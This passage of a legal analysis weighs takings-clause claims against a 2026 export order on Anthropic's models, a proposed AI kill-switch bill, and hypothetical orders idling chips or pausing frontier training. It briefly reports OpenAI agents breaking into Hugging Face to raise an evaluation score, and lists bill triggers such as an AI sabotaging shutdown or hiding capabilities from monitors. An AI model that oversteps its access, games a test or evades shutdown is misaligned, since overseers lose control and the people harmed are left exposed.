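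Anthropic could have replied that it had not needed a license to serve foreign customers before June 12. The advisory opinions that cast doubt on the order's legality would also have helped Anthropic as evidence of investment-backed expectations, because they gave companies good reason to expect that remote access would stay uncontrolled.

The economic impact would have been much harder to prove. If a new model is a company's leading product for six months, 19 days is about 10 percent of that period, and if it leads for a year, about 5 percent. The weeks just after a launch may be worth more than average, but customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, so the company presumably kept some of the revenue. A court might also have compared the loss with the value of the whole business, which would have made it look even smaller.

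The government could have disputed part of even that loss, because the order restricted only foreign nationals and Anthropic itself cut off Americans. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the company "concluded" it had to shut the models down for everyone. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* called the shutdown voluntary "in a manner of speaking," since the company was acting under threat of penalties.

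Anthropic had the stronger argument, at least at first. It had no time to build a nationality check, and leaving the models on would have violated the order. The government had to pay in *Yancey*, the avian flu case, even though the family sold the birds itself. If the order had lasted long enough to give Anthropic a reasonable time to set up a check, its argument would have weakened, because a court could then have treated the continued loss of American customers as the company's own decision.

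*Yancey* might also have helped Anthropic on the character of the government action, if the company could have shown that its model did not pose the risk that worried officials. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including several less capable ones of its own, could write the same exploit code. The government could have answered that it was worried about what the next jailbreak might release. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

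The order also named only Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order while Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. These facts would have supported an argument that officials had singled the company out unfairly.

That argument could have weakened Anthropic's claim, however. Under *Darby*, the eviction case, doubts about the export rules would not by themselves have defeated the claim. But if the company had proved that officials were using those rules as a pretext to punish it, the government could have argued that the officials had not acted in good faith, and that the order was therefore not an authorized act for which it had to pay.

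Anthropic's promise of computing time would not have supported a takings claim either. The company presented its commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, and a voluntary contribution is not a taking. A company might have a claim if Commerce demanded computing time in return for a license, because *Horne* and *Cedar Point* limit such conditions.

### Who could order a longer halt

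Commerce could not easily turn the June order into a general pause, because export controls depend on a foreign person or destination. An American company whose American employees train a model in the United States is not exporting anything. Commerce has a stronger case for controlling access to model weights than to a model's answers, because weights are more plausibly technology. A control on weights could slow a training run by keeping foreign researchers away from it, but it would not forbid the run.

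The president's emergency economic powers also apply largely where foreign interests are involved. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from those powers, which might include a model's answers. A president cannot simply act alone, either. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security, which does not authorize a halt. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities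 advanced enough to qualify. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. This did not make the Anthropic order illegal, since Commerce relied on the 2018 statute, not the executive order. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that Congress might consider the two approaches together.

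A company that delays a release under the voluntary framework would have little basis for a takings claim unless it could show that it had no real choice. If officials can get a delay by asking for one, the government avoids most of the risk of having to pay compensation. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

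### The AI Kill Switch Act

A mandatory halt of any length would have a much stronger legal basis if Congress authorized it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a limited version in July 2026. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems they offer to others, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop *inference* (running a finished model to produce answers) and to cut off users or shut the system down.

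The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
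- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill also mentions throttling a system's "compute allocation," but only among the measures the secretary must consider when writing the general rules. The list of emergency actions does not include throttling compute, although that list is not exclusive.

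A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and seek review in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The maximum penalty for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day, so a company that defied an order for as long as the Anthropic controls lasted could owe $360 million.

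Like S. 4214, the bill neither provides for compensation nor rules out a Tucker Act suit. The government would usually have a good defense, because an order would follow an incident involving the company's own system. Such a system is much more like Maritrans's single-hull barges, which risked leaking, than the Yanceys' healthy birds. But the bill sets no maximum length for an order, and a company would have a stronger case if a shutdown continued long after the company had fixed the problem.

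H.R. 9917 would probably not have authorized the Anthropic order. Amazon's researchers had got a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked. That does not clearly fit any of the bill's four incidents, and the bill excludes structured testing.

It also does not mention training. It applies to systems that a company already operates and offers to others, so it would not ordinarily cover a model still in training. The secretary could revise the definitions by rule, but extending a power to shut down working systems so that it also forbids frontier training would be open to the same objections that lawyers made to the export order.

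Lieu said on August 6 that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Another bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9925, on risk oversight and independent evaluation, went to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

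## A hypothetical order to idle privately owned AI hardware

Suppose Congress passes a valid law that requires owners to switch off their AI chips for a fixed period. The owners keep title and possession, and no official enters their buildings or uses their equipment. The order would not be a physical taking, because it would resemble the closing of the gold mines more than the seizure of the coal mines. An owner seeking compensation would have to rely on the *Penn Central* test, or on the total-loss rule if the order lasted as long as the chips did. Under either, much of the argument would be over how much value the chips had lost.

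### Why the value might not come back

In *Tahoe-Sierra*, Justice Stevens assumed that land regains its value once a building ban ends. That is reasonable for a vacant lot, which can hold the same house three years later. But people will pay to use a chip for only a limited number of years, and those years pass whether or not it is running. If an order idles a chip with a five-year life for one year, the owner has only four years left to use it, and these may be its least profitable.

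The length of that life is disputed. Large technology companies spread the cost of AI hardware over roughly five or six years in their accounts. According to Fortune (2026), the analyst Brightman thinks the hardware stops paying for itself much sooner, and contrasts it with steel mills and railroad tracks, which companies wrote off over 40 to 45 years. The National Law Review reports that the investor Michael Burry puts the real replacement cycle at two to three years, while the chipmaker Nvidia says its customers' experience supports four to six. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) notes that in January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology. Meta lengthened its estimate that year. SiliconANGLE expects the big cloud companies to settle on five years.

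If the chips have a short useful life, that would help an owner's takings claim, because a pause of a given length would use up a larger share of that life. But a company that had told investors its chips last six years would have trouble persuading a judge that they last three.

Rental prices are the best evidence of how fast chips lose value, and many rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In November, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said customers were renewing long leases on chips of that generation at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

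Rental prices rose less for older chips and fell for the oldest, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks the prices that cloud providers post. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 through 2023. For the oldest group, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06, or about 22 percent a year. These figures are rough because the mix of chips and providers changes from month to month.

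The government could use the 2026 prices to argue that chips hold their value better than critics expected. According to the research firm Alpine Macro, better software can make a five-year-old Nvidia chip two to three times as fast as it was when new, and running finished models often doesn't require the latest hardware (Fortune, 2025). But even if hourly prices were higher after the order ended, the owner would still have lost the hours when the chips sat idle.

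### How much an idle period costs

Suppose a new chip would earn rent for T years, and the rent falls steadily at a rate of r per year. If an order idles the chip for the first d years, the owner loses this share of the chip's lifetime income:

L = (1 − e^(−rd)) / (1 − e^(−rT))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The top of the fraction is proportional to the income from the idle period, and the bottom to the income from the chip's whole life. If rents stay level, the loss is d divided by T, the straight-line figure.

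With a five-year life and r = 0.4, a one-year order gives 0.330 divided by 0.865, or about 38 percent. That rate means that rents fall by a third each year, which is faster than the decline in even Sarı's oldest group. It is therefore a pessimistic assumption and not a description of the market in 2026. The table compares it with some alternatives:

| Life of the chips and trend in rents | 6 months idle | 12 months idle | 36 months idle |
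|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, falling at r = 0.4 | 21% | 38% | 81% |
| Five years, falling at r = 0.25 | 16% | 31% | 74% |
| Five years, level | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Five years, rising at 8% a year | 8% | 17% | 55% |
| Three years, falling at r = 0.4 | 26% | 47% | 100% |

The second row roughly matches the decline in Sarı's oldest group, and the fourth the rise in the middle one.

All these figures assume that the chips are new, that they become obsolete on a fixed date regardless of use, and that the owner loses all income and saves nothing while they are off. The figures also don't discount future income, and doing so at 5 percent a year would raise the 38 percent to about 41. Older chips would lose a larger share of their remaining value, about 60 percent under a one-year order if they had two years left. But if running a chip wears it out, a year off would lengthen its life and reduce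 the loss.

Profits can also fall faster than rents, because an old chip uses as much electricity as it did when new. That is one reason an owner's appraiser might choose a rate as high as 0.4 even if rents were falling more slowly.

A six-month order would probably not be a taking. Even the 21 percent figure is only slightly above the loss of about 18 percent in *CCA Associates*, the case about subsidized apartments, where the owner received no compensation. Maritrans also received none for the 13.1 percent loss on its barges. A 12-month order would give owners a better argument, but 38 percent is only about half of the 75 percent loss caused by a regulation that Brennan cited in *Penn Central* as not being a taking.

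At 36 months the result is much less certain. A loss of 81 percent falls between the two large losses Brennan cited, of 75 and 87.5 percent, and the owners lost both cases. But those cases concerned land that the owners could still use in other ways. An owner of idle chips would have no income from them for three years and would then get back equipment near the end of its life. If rents were level, the loss would be 60 percent and the claim noticeably weaker. In a 32-month freeze, as long as the one at Lake Tahoe, the owner of new chips would lose about 76 percent at the faster rate of decline, compared with 12 to 22 percent for the Tahoe lot in the earlier example.

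The other *Penn Central* factors could decide a close case. An owner who bought chips before the order could argue, as Maritrans did, that it reasonably expected to use them for their full working lives. The order would also idle chips used to forecast the weather or answer customers' questions, and their owners could cite *Yancey*, the avian flu case.

The government would answer that officials cannot easily tell what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside signs such as power consumption if a well-resourced government were trying to hide that work. But they also describe a less drastic option, which is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. This could prevent the group from taking part efficiently in a large training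 run while still letting it run finished models. An owner whose chips already had such limits could cite them as evidence that its equipment did not pose the risk.

### The chips, the data center or the company

The percentages so far are based on treating the chips as the whole property. The best precedent for doing so is *Maritrans*, in which the Federal Circuit measured the loss against the barges rather than the shipping company. The government would probably prefer to count the data center as well. Under *Murr*, a court can consider whether one part of a property adds value to the rest, and a building designed for AI chips is worth much more with them than without.

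Suppose the chips make up 60 percent of a data center's value, and the building and its electrical connection make up the rest. If the building lasts indefinitely, a year without income reduces its value by about 5 percent at an interest rate of 5 percent. With r = 0.4, a 12-month order would then reduce the data center's total value by about 25 percent, compared with 38 percent for the chips alone. A 36-month order would reduce the total by about 54 percent.

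If the court measured the loss against the value of the entire company, and the idled chips made up a tenth of that value, the loss would be about 4 percent for a 12-month order and 8 percent for a 36-month order. A large technology company would then have almost no claim, but using the entire company's value would make less difference to a company that does little except rent out AI chips.

A customer may bear the loss instead of the owner. AI developers rent very large clusters for four or five years. If a contract makes the developer pay even when the chips are off, the developer would bear most of the cost, and the owner may lose little until the contract ends. *Omnia*, the steel case, would make it hard for the developer to win a takings claim unless it had leased particular machines.

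### An order as long as the chips' life

If new chips last five years and the order lasts five years, the formula gives a loss of 100 percent at any rate of decline. *Tahoe-Sierra* would then help the owner, because it requires courts to look at the property's whole life. The order would cover all of it, leaving no time for the chips to recover their value.

Because *Maritrans* applied the total-loss rule to barges, the government would have trouble persuading the Federal Circuit that the rule does not cover chips. Its better argument would be that the loss was not total. Some owners still rent out chips more than five years old. If the chips could have worked for eight years, a five-year order would take about 90 percent of their value if rents fell at r = 0.4 throughout, and about 63 percent if rents stayed level. Both figures are well below the 99.4 percent loss in *Lost Tree*, so an owner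 would need good evidence that its chips would be worthless when the order ended.

The right to sell could also defeat the claim. If owners could export idle chips to a country that still allowed their use, they might recover much of what they had paid, especially during a shortage. An order that also banned exports would leave few buyers, because any American buyer would have to keep the chips idle too. Congress could reduce its legal risk by allowing exports to countries it trusted, but the chips would then run abroad, which might defeat the order's purpose.

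### From idling to physical control

Officials could not enforce an idling order for long without a way to check the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one detailed plan for doing this, in the form of a draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a long halt to the most advanced AI development. No government has adopted the treaty.

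Article V of the draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to move these clusters into facilities declared to an international body. Owners would keep title, and large data centers could generally stay where they were. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger facilities, but their owners could keep using them remotely. The international body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips in advance.

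Under Article VII, inspectors could be present continuously, and monitoring might include tamper-proof cameras and devices that could disable chips remotely. Most chips could keep running existing models. But the part of the draft closest to the hypothetical order would require chips to be switched off if the international body decided that it could not rule out prohibited uses. Inspectors or approved devices would confirm that the chips stayed off.

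Adding these measures to an American idling law would bring it closer to a physical taking. Occasional safety inspections would probably not make it one, because *Cedar Point* allows reasonable inspections as a condition of a license. Resident inspectors would pose a greater legal risk to the government. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear plant, but those plants operate under federal licenses. If Congress licensed large AI clusters and could show a real connection between the inspectors and the danger, it could probably require resident inspectors there. Without a license or another legal ground for entry, an owner could argue that inspectors who stayed all day were a greater intrusion than union organizers who came for three hours.

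Attaching government-owned locks to the chips would probably be the first step that clearly counted as a physical taking, as the cable equipment did in the 1982 case, unless the owner had accepted the locks as a valid condition of a license. A rule requiring owners to install their own locks would be easier to defend, because the government would not be occupying anything. Software that only kept the chips off would also be closer to regulation. If the software let officials choose which jobs could run, the government would have much the same control it had over the coal mines.

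Whether forced relocation is a taking depends on who holds the chips afterward. Scher and colleagues do not consider the move overly onerous, since companies already use computers in other people's buildings, but those companies agreed to do so. *Horne* protects owners when the government carries their property away, so moving chips into a federal warehouse would almost certainly be a physical taking, even if nobody switched them on. An owner who could choose among private facilities and still control access to its own machines would have a weaker claim. If the government used the chips for its own work, even briefly, that would be a taking under *Pewee*.

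The draft treaty does not promise owners compensation. The commentary on Article V suggests that the United States might use eminent domain for the consolidation and pay for what it took. An appendix suggests voluntary programs in which governments could buy chips or offer benefits such as cheaper electricity to owners who moved them. Neither passage would entitle owners to payment. But a treaty cannot release the United States from the Fifth Amendment, so an owner could still argue that the American law implementing the treaty was a taking.

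The treaty might also make some chips lose value more slowly. Article VIII restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, so existing chips would face less competition from better ones. A chip switched off for a year under the treaty could be worth more afterward than one idled by the United States alone while other countries kept improving their hardware. The government could argue that Stevens's assumption that value returns when a ban ends still holds, although the treaty has no end date.

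### What a rental award would cost

If a court found a taking for a limited period, it would probably base the award on the chips' rental value. Consider a cluster of 10,000 H100s that would otherwise have been rented out every hour of the year. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One year's rent would come to:

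- about $240 million at the transaction price
- about $309 million at the advertised price

The owner would ask for the higher figure, and the government would point out that customers often pay less than the advertised price. The government could also subtract costs the owner avoided, such as electricity. At 700 watts each, the chips would have used about 61 million kilowatt-hours in a year, worth about $5 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 2 percent of the lower figure. The owner would also save on cooling and perhaps on staff. If the cluster was already committed under an old contract at $1.70 an hour, the lost rent would be about $149 million.

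A newer cluster would cost much more. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 50-megawatt cluster has about 24,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Renting them for a year would cost about $1.1 billion at $5.45 per chip per hour, Sarı's median for the newest group of chips. This figure is rough because that group includes other kinds of chips.

Rising rents would make a regulatory taking harder to prove, because a given idle period would account for a smaller share of the chips' lifetime income, but they would also increase the award if the owner won. A nationwide order would take most American chips off the market, and rents for the few still running could be far higher than usual. The court would therefore have to estimate what rents would have been without the order.

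The government could also argue that it owed much less. If it put its own locks on chips that a valid law already required to be off, it could say that the locks took only a little space and that the law caused the lost rent. The owner would reply that the ban and the locks were parts of one scheme. *Horne* supports the owner somewhat, because the Court used the raisins' full market value even though the Hornes accepted that the government could have banned their sale. But the government itself had chosen that figure when it fined the Hornes, so a court could still separate the two losses in an AI case.

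For a long order, the government might do better to buy the chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,250 each, 10,000 H100s would cost roughly $313 million. Three years' rent would be about $720 million if prices stayed at $2.74 an hour, and about $419 million if they fell at r = 0.4. Part of that rent pays for the building, electricity and staff, so the comparison somewhat overstates the saving. Even at the lower rent, the government could pay a third more than the 2025 price and still spend slightly less than on rent.

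## A hypothetical federal pause on frontier training

Suppose Congress passes a law that, for a fixed period, bars anyone in the United States from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Companies may keep selling access to the models they already have, train smaller ones, and use or rent out their hardware for any other work. As with the idling order, assume that the statute is valid and that officials do not take control of any property. Owners would have a weaker takings claim against this pause than against an order to switch their chips off, because most of the equipment could still earn money.

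### What property the pause would affect

A company's largest loss from a pause would be a model it had not yet trained. That loss would be a weak basis for a takings claim, because the prospect of future profit is not property. The company would have to show that the pause had burdened something it already owned.

The developer's chips are the easiest property to base a takings claim on, since it plainly owns them and the pause would restrict their use. Its contracts for computing time are also property, but the government would cite *Omnia*, the steel case, to argue that the pause only frustrated them. The government would prefer to define the property at issue as a right to conduct frontier training, since the owner of the *Atlantic Star* lost under that approach.

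Finished model weights are property too, mainly as trade secrets. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that other forms of intellectual property fit them badly. Copyright probably does not cover weights because they come from a mathematical process rather than a human author, and a company cannot patent an abstract idea such as a new algorithm. Trade secret law can protect the weights, the selection of training data and the technical know-how if the company keeps them secret, so it does not protect weights that a developer has published for anyone to download.

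A training run that the pause interrupts is a harder case. The company's partly trained weights are probably a trade secret, like finished weights. If the company could resume the run later, it would lose only time. If the pause lasted until the unfinished model was obsolete, the company might lose everything it had spent on the run.

### Why disclosing a secret is different

The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and to release some of it to the public. The Court held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. Whether using or releasing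 them would be a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide statute did not promise secrecy. There was no taking, because a company in an industry of such long-standing public concern should have known that the government might later favor disclosure.
- From then through September 30, 1978, the statute promised to protect trade secrets. Breaking that promise would be a taking unless the law's arbitration procedure made up for the loss.
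- After that, the statute openly allowed the agency to use and disclose data. There was no taking, because Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway.

Monsanto could still have used its data after the agency released them, for example to develop other products. The Supreme Court considered this irrelevant, because the value of a trade secret lies in the advantage it gives over competitors who don't have it. Under a training pause, by contrast, an AI company would keep its weights and methods to itself but could not use them to train a larger model. The weights and methods might become outdated during a long pause, but the government would not have disclosed them to anyone.

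Disclosure was also decisive in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of amount and let the state publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health." The companies had spent millions of dollars on their formulas, and publication would have made it easier to copy brands worth billions. Two of the three judges found a taking, for different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella, using the *Penn Central* test, thought the companies could reasonably expect their formulas to stay secret despite heavy regulation of tobacco, and called the possible loss "tremendous." For him, the deciding factor was that publication would destroy the secrets completely. Judge Bruce Selya preferred a stricter rule that left less room for balancing.

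Torruella also wrote that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets. An AI company might quote this against a pause whose benefits were unproven. But he wrote it three years before *Lingle* removed the question of whether a regulation works from takings law.

Musser warns that AI regulation may produce more disputes like *Philip Morris*, because legislators often choose disclosure rules when they can't agree on standards. xAI has already sued over a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret, and xAI appealed. Musser expects more detailed rules to face stronger challenges and suggests that regulators consider rules of conduct instead.

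A training pause regulates conduct, so the warning would apply mainly to its enforcement. Officials might demand records of how companies trained their models. If the statute let them publish methods or data sources from those records, a company could have a good takings claim over the disclosure even if it had none over the pause itself.

### How much of the loss reuse would remove

Under the formula for idle chips, a 12-month order cost the owner of new chips about 38 percent of their lifetime income if rents fell quickly. That assumed the chips earned nothing while they were off. If the owner of chips released from training recovers 80 percent of the income by putting them to other work, only a fifth of the loss remains, or about 8 percent. The table applies the same calculation to other periods, with a second column for an owner that recovers only half:

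| Length of the restriction | Chips idle | Half of income recovered | 80% of income recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 38% | 19% | 8% |
| 24 months | 64% | 32% | 13% |
| Five years, the chips' whole life | 100% | 50% | 20% |

The 80 percent figure is an assumption, but demand for computing in 2026 makes it plausible. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that is turning customers away can quickly find paying work for chips it no longer needs for training. An owner might recover less if every developer moved its chips to other work at once and rents fell, or if it had paid extra for networking equipment that only a very large training run needs.

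The pause would also affect only some of a developer's chips. If the developer used 40 percent of them for frontier training, a 12-month pause would cost about 3 percent of the value of all its chips. The developer could keep selling its existing models, which is a large business. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026).

A company would object that it doesn't train models to earn rent on its chips, and that the next model might be worth far more. Even if a court agreed to count that value, a delay would remove only part of it. A two-year delay reduces the value of a future project by about 9 percent at an interest rate of 5 percent a year, or by about 31 percent at the 20 percent return an investor in a risky venture might demand. The loss could be much larger if a foreign competitor released a better model first, but the company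 would then have to prove what both models would have earned, including the one it never built.

A general pause would also benefit each company by keeping its existing models competitive for longer, since no American rival could train a larger one. Holmes relied on a similar benefit in *Mahon*, the coal case. The benefit would be uneven, though. The company with the best model on the market would gain the most, while a company about to overtake it might lose more than it gained.

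### What developers could have expected

No federal law required a license for frontier training when companies bought the chips they were using in 2026. In September of that year, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An owner would cite both facts. But a remark to reporters is much weaker than the promise in the pesticide statute, and Congress is free to disagree with the president.

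The government's best evidence would come from the developers themselves:

- In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.
- In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the remark.
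- In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework.
- In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing certain frontier training runs.
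- In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included a speed limit among his proposals for AI legislation, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes.

After statements like these, neither company could easily claim that a pause was a complete surprise. But the statements all date from 2026, after the companies had invested heavily. A company can also believe that the industry should slow down without expecting to bear the cost of a compulsory halt. Maritrans won on the question of expectations even though the Coast Guard had proposed requiring double hulls and then abandoned the proposal. An AI company could similarly argue that bills Congress never passed do not defeat its expectations.

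The government could cite the first period in *Monsanto*, when the company had no assurance because no regulation covered the exact point. But the comparison is imperfect because the federal government had by then regulated pesticides for decades, and it has no similar history with AI training. The date of purchase would therefore matter a good deal. This factor would probably favor a company slightly for chips it bought in 2024, but it would favor the government for chips bought after the June 2026 order against Anthropic and the introduction of H.R. 9917, the kill-switch bill.

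In *TakeTok*, Marien offers the government a bolder argument. The article considers the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or face a US ban. Marien assumes that a ban would destroy the entire value of the American business and still concludes that the government would owe nothing. Marien would have courts ask whether governments had pursued the same goal before and whether the company could have expected the means used. Under this test, a foreign company should expect embargoes and import bans because governments have long used them to protect national security. Marien would have courts rule for the government even after a total loss if the owner lacked reasonable expectations.

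Part of this applies to a training pause. National security is an equally familiar goal for AI rules, and Marien sensibly warns courts not to demand close historical parallels when they consider a young industry. But the precedents on embargoes and imports offer little guidance on an American company that trains a model at home. Marien also treats the total-loss rule as limited to land, whereas the Federal Circuit applied it to barges. The government would rarely need the most ambitious part of the argument, because a training pause would leave the chips with most of their value.

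*Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), a case Marien discusses, could help the government more than the article's own theory. The Nixon administration had encouraged a company to build a nuclear plant, and private investors had spent more than $200 million on it when later administrations stopped the project for fear of spreading nuclear weapons. The Federal Circuit found no taking, reasoning that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way "injurious to the safety of the general public." As with an interrupted training run, the investors had spent heavily and the feared harm had not happened. But the nuclear industry already depended on federal licenses, and the decision came before *Lucas* made it harder for the government to justify a total loss of property value by citing public danger.

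### The pauses that companies chose for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily held back frontier training in the autumn of 2026, and a court could compare a federal pause with those decisions. In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only once it had more safeguards. Condon reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. The first halt, after the Hugging Face break-in, lasted two weeks, according to Kahn.

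Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's current models stayed available and that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. The company could therefore put some of its staff, as well as its chips, to other uses.

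A six-month federal pause would be about four times as long as Anthropic's minimum delay and 13 times as long as OpenAI's two-week halt. A two-year pause would be about 17 times as long as Anthropic's minimum delay. The government could cite the voluntary pauses as evidence that responsible developers regard a halt of several weeks as a normal precaution, but they are much weaker support for a halt of several years.

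An owner could quote Amodei, who called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Amodei was describing a delay that Anthropic's competitors did not have to match. A general pause would stop other American companies too, so the main competitive threat would come from abroad. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A two-year pause could outlast that lead, so it would give an owner much stronger evidence of lasting harm than a six-month pause would.

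### A general safety rule or an order against one company

The character of the government action would probably favor the government if the pause applied to everyone above the same threshold. Officials would not use the companies' chips or acquire their models, and *Penn Central* allows general rules that burden only a few owners.

The government would still want to show that the danger came from the training it was banning. The events of 2026 make that easier, because some of the harm did not come from customers misusing finished products. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its own training. An owner could answer that isolating the models better would have prevented the break-in without a ban on training. An owner that could prove its own runs were securely isolated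 could also cite *Yancey*, the avian flu case. The government would reply that isolation does not remove the danger of a capable model that someone later steals or releases.

The government would need a better explanation for an order against one company than for an industry-wide pause. If the order followed an incident involving that company's own model, a court could see it as a response to a specific danger. If competitors doing the same work remained free to continue, the company could argue that officials had singled it out unfairly, which would help its takings claim on the character of the government action. The company would also lose more money, because its rivals could use the pause to overtake it, and that would help its claim on economic impact.

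### The best case for each side

The owner with the best claim would probably be a small company that only trained frontier models. Suppose that in 2024 it bought a cluster designed for training and that it has no finished model to sell. The pause begins halfway through its first large run, has no end date and allows no exceptions. The company has good evidence that its systems are secure but can't present it under the order. By the time the pause ends, the company's partly trained weights are worthless.

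This company could argue that the weights were a separate piece of property and that the government had destroyed nearly all their value. *Maritrans* gives that argument some support, because the court measured the loss barge by barge. Under *Armstrong*, the company could add that a few owners were paying for everybody's safety. The government would answer that the weights were part of a larger business, which could still rent out or sell its chips. The company would also struggle to prove what the unfinished model had been worth. Its spending on the training run would be some evidence, but the finished model might have sold for much more or for nothing.

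The government would have its strongest case if the pause were short and the developer large. It could show from the developer's own accounts that the chips had moved to paying work, and from the developer's own statements that the company had wanted the industry to slow down. It could cite the gold-mine case on closing a lawful business, *Tahoe-Sierra* on temporary bans, and *Bass*, the drilling-permit case, on delays for a safety study. In six months, the developer would have lost perhaps 4 percent of the value of the affected chips, and a much smaller share of the company's value.

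### Six months, two years or no end date

A six-month pause would almost certainly not require compensation. Even an owner that recovered only half of its usual income would lose about 10 percent of its chips' value, less than the 13.1 percent that Maritrans lost on its barges. An owner whose training run was interrupted might lose more, but in most cases it could restart the run after six months.

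A two-year pause would probably not require compensation either, though the government would have to justify it more fully. If owners recovered 80 percent of the income, the loss would be about 13 percent, almost the same as in *Maritrans*. If they recovered half, it would be 32 percent, and some owners might have a respectable claim if the other factors also favored them. The pause would be shorter than the 32-month freeze at Lake Tahoe but long enough for the "special skepticism" Justice Stevens mentioned. The government would need evidence that it was using the time to study the danger or write permanent rules.

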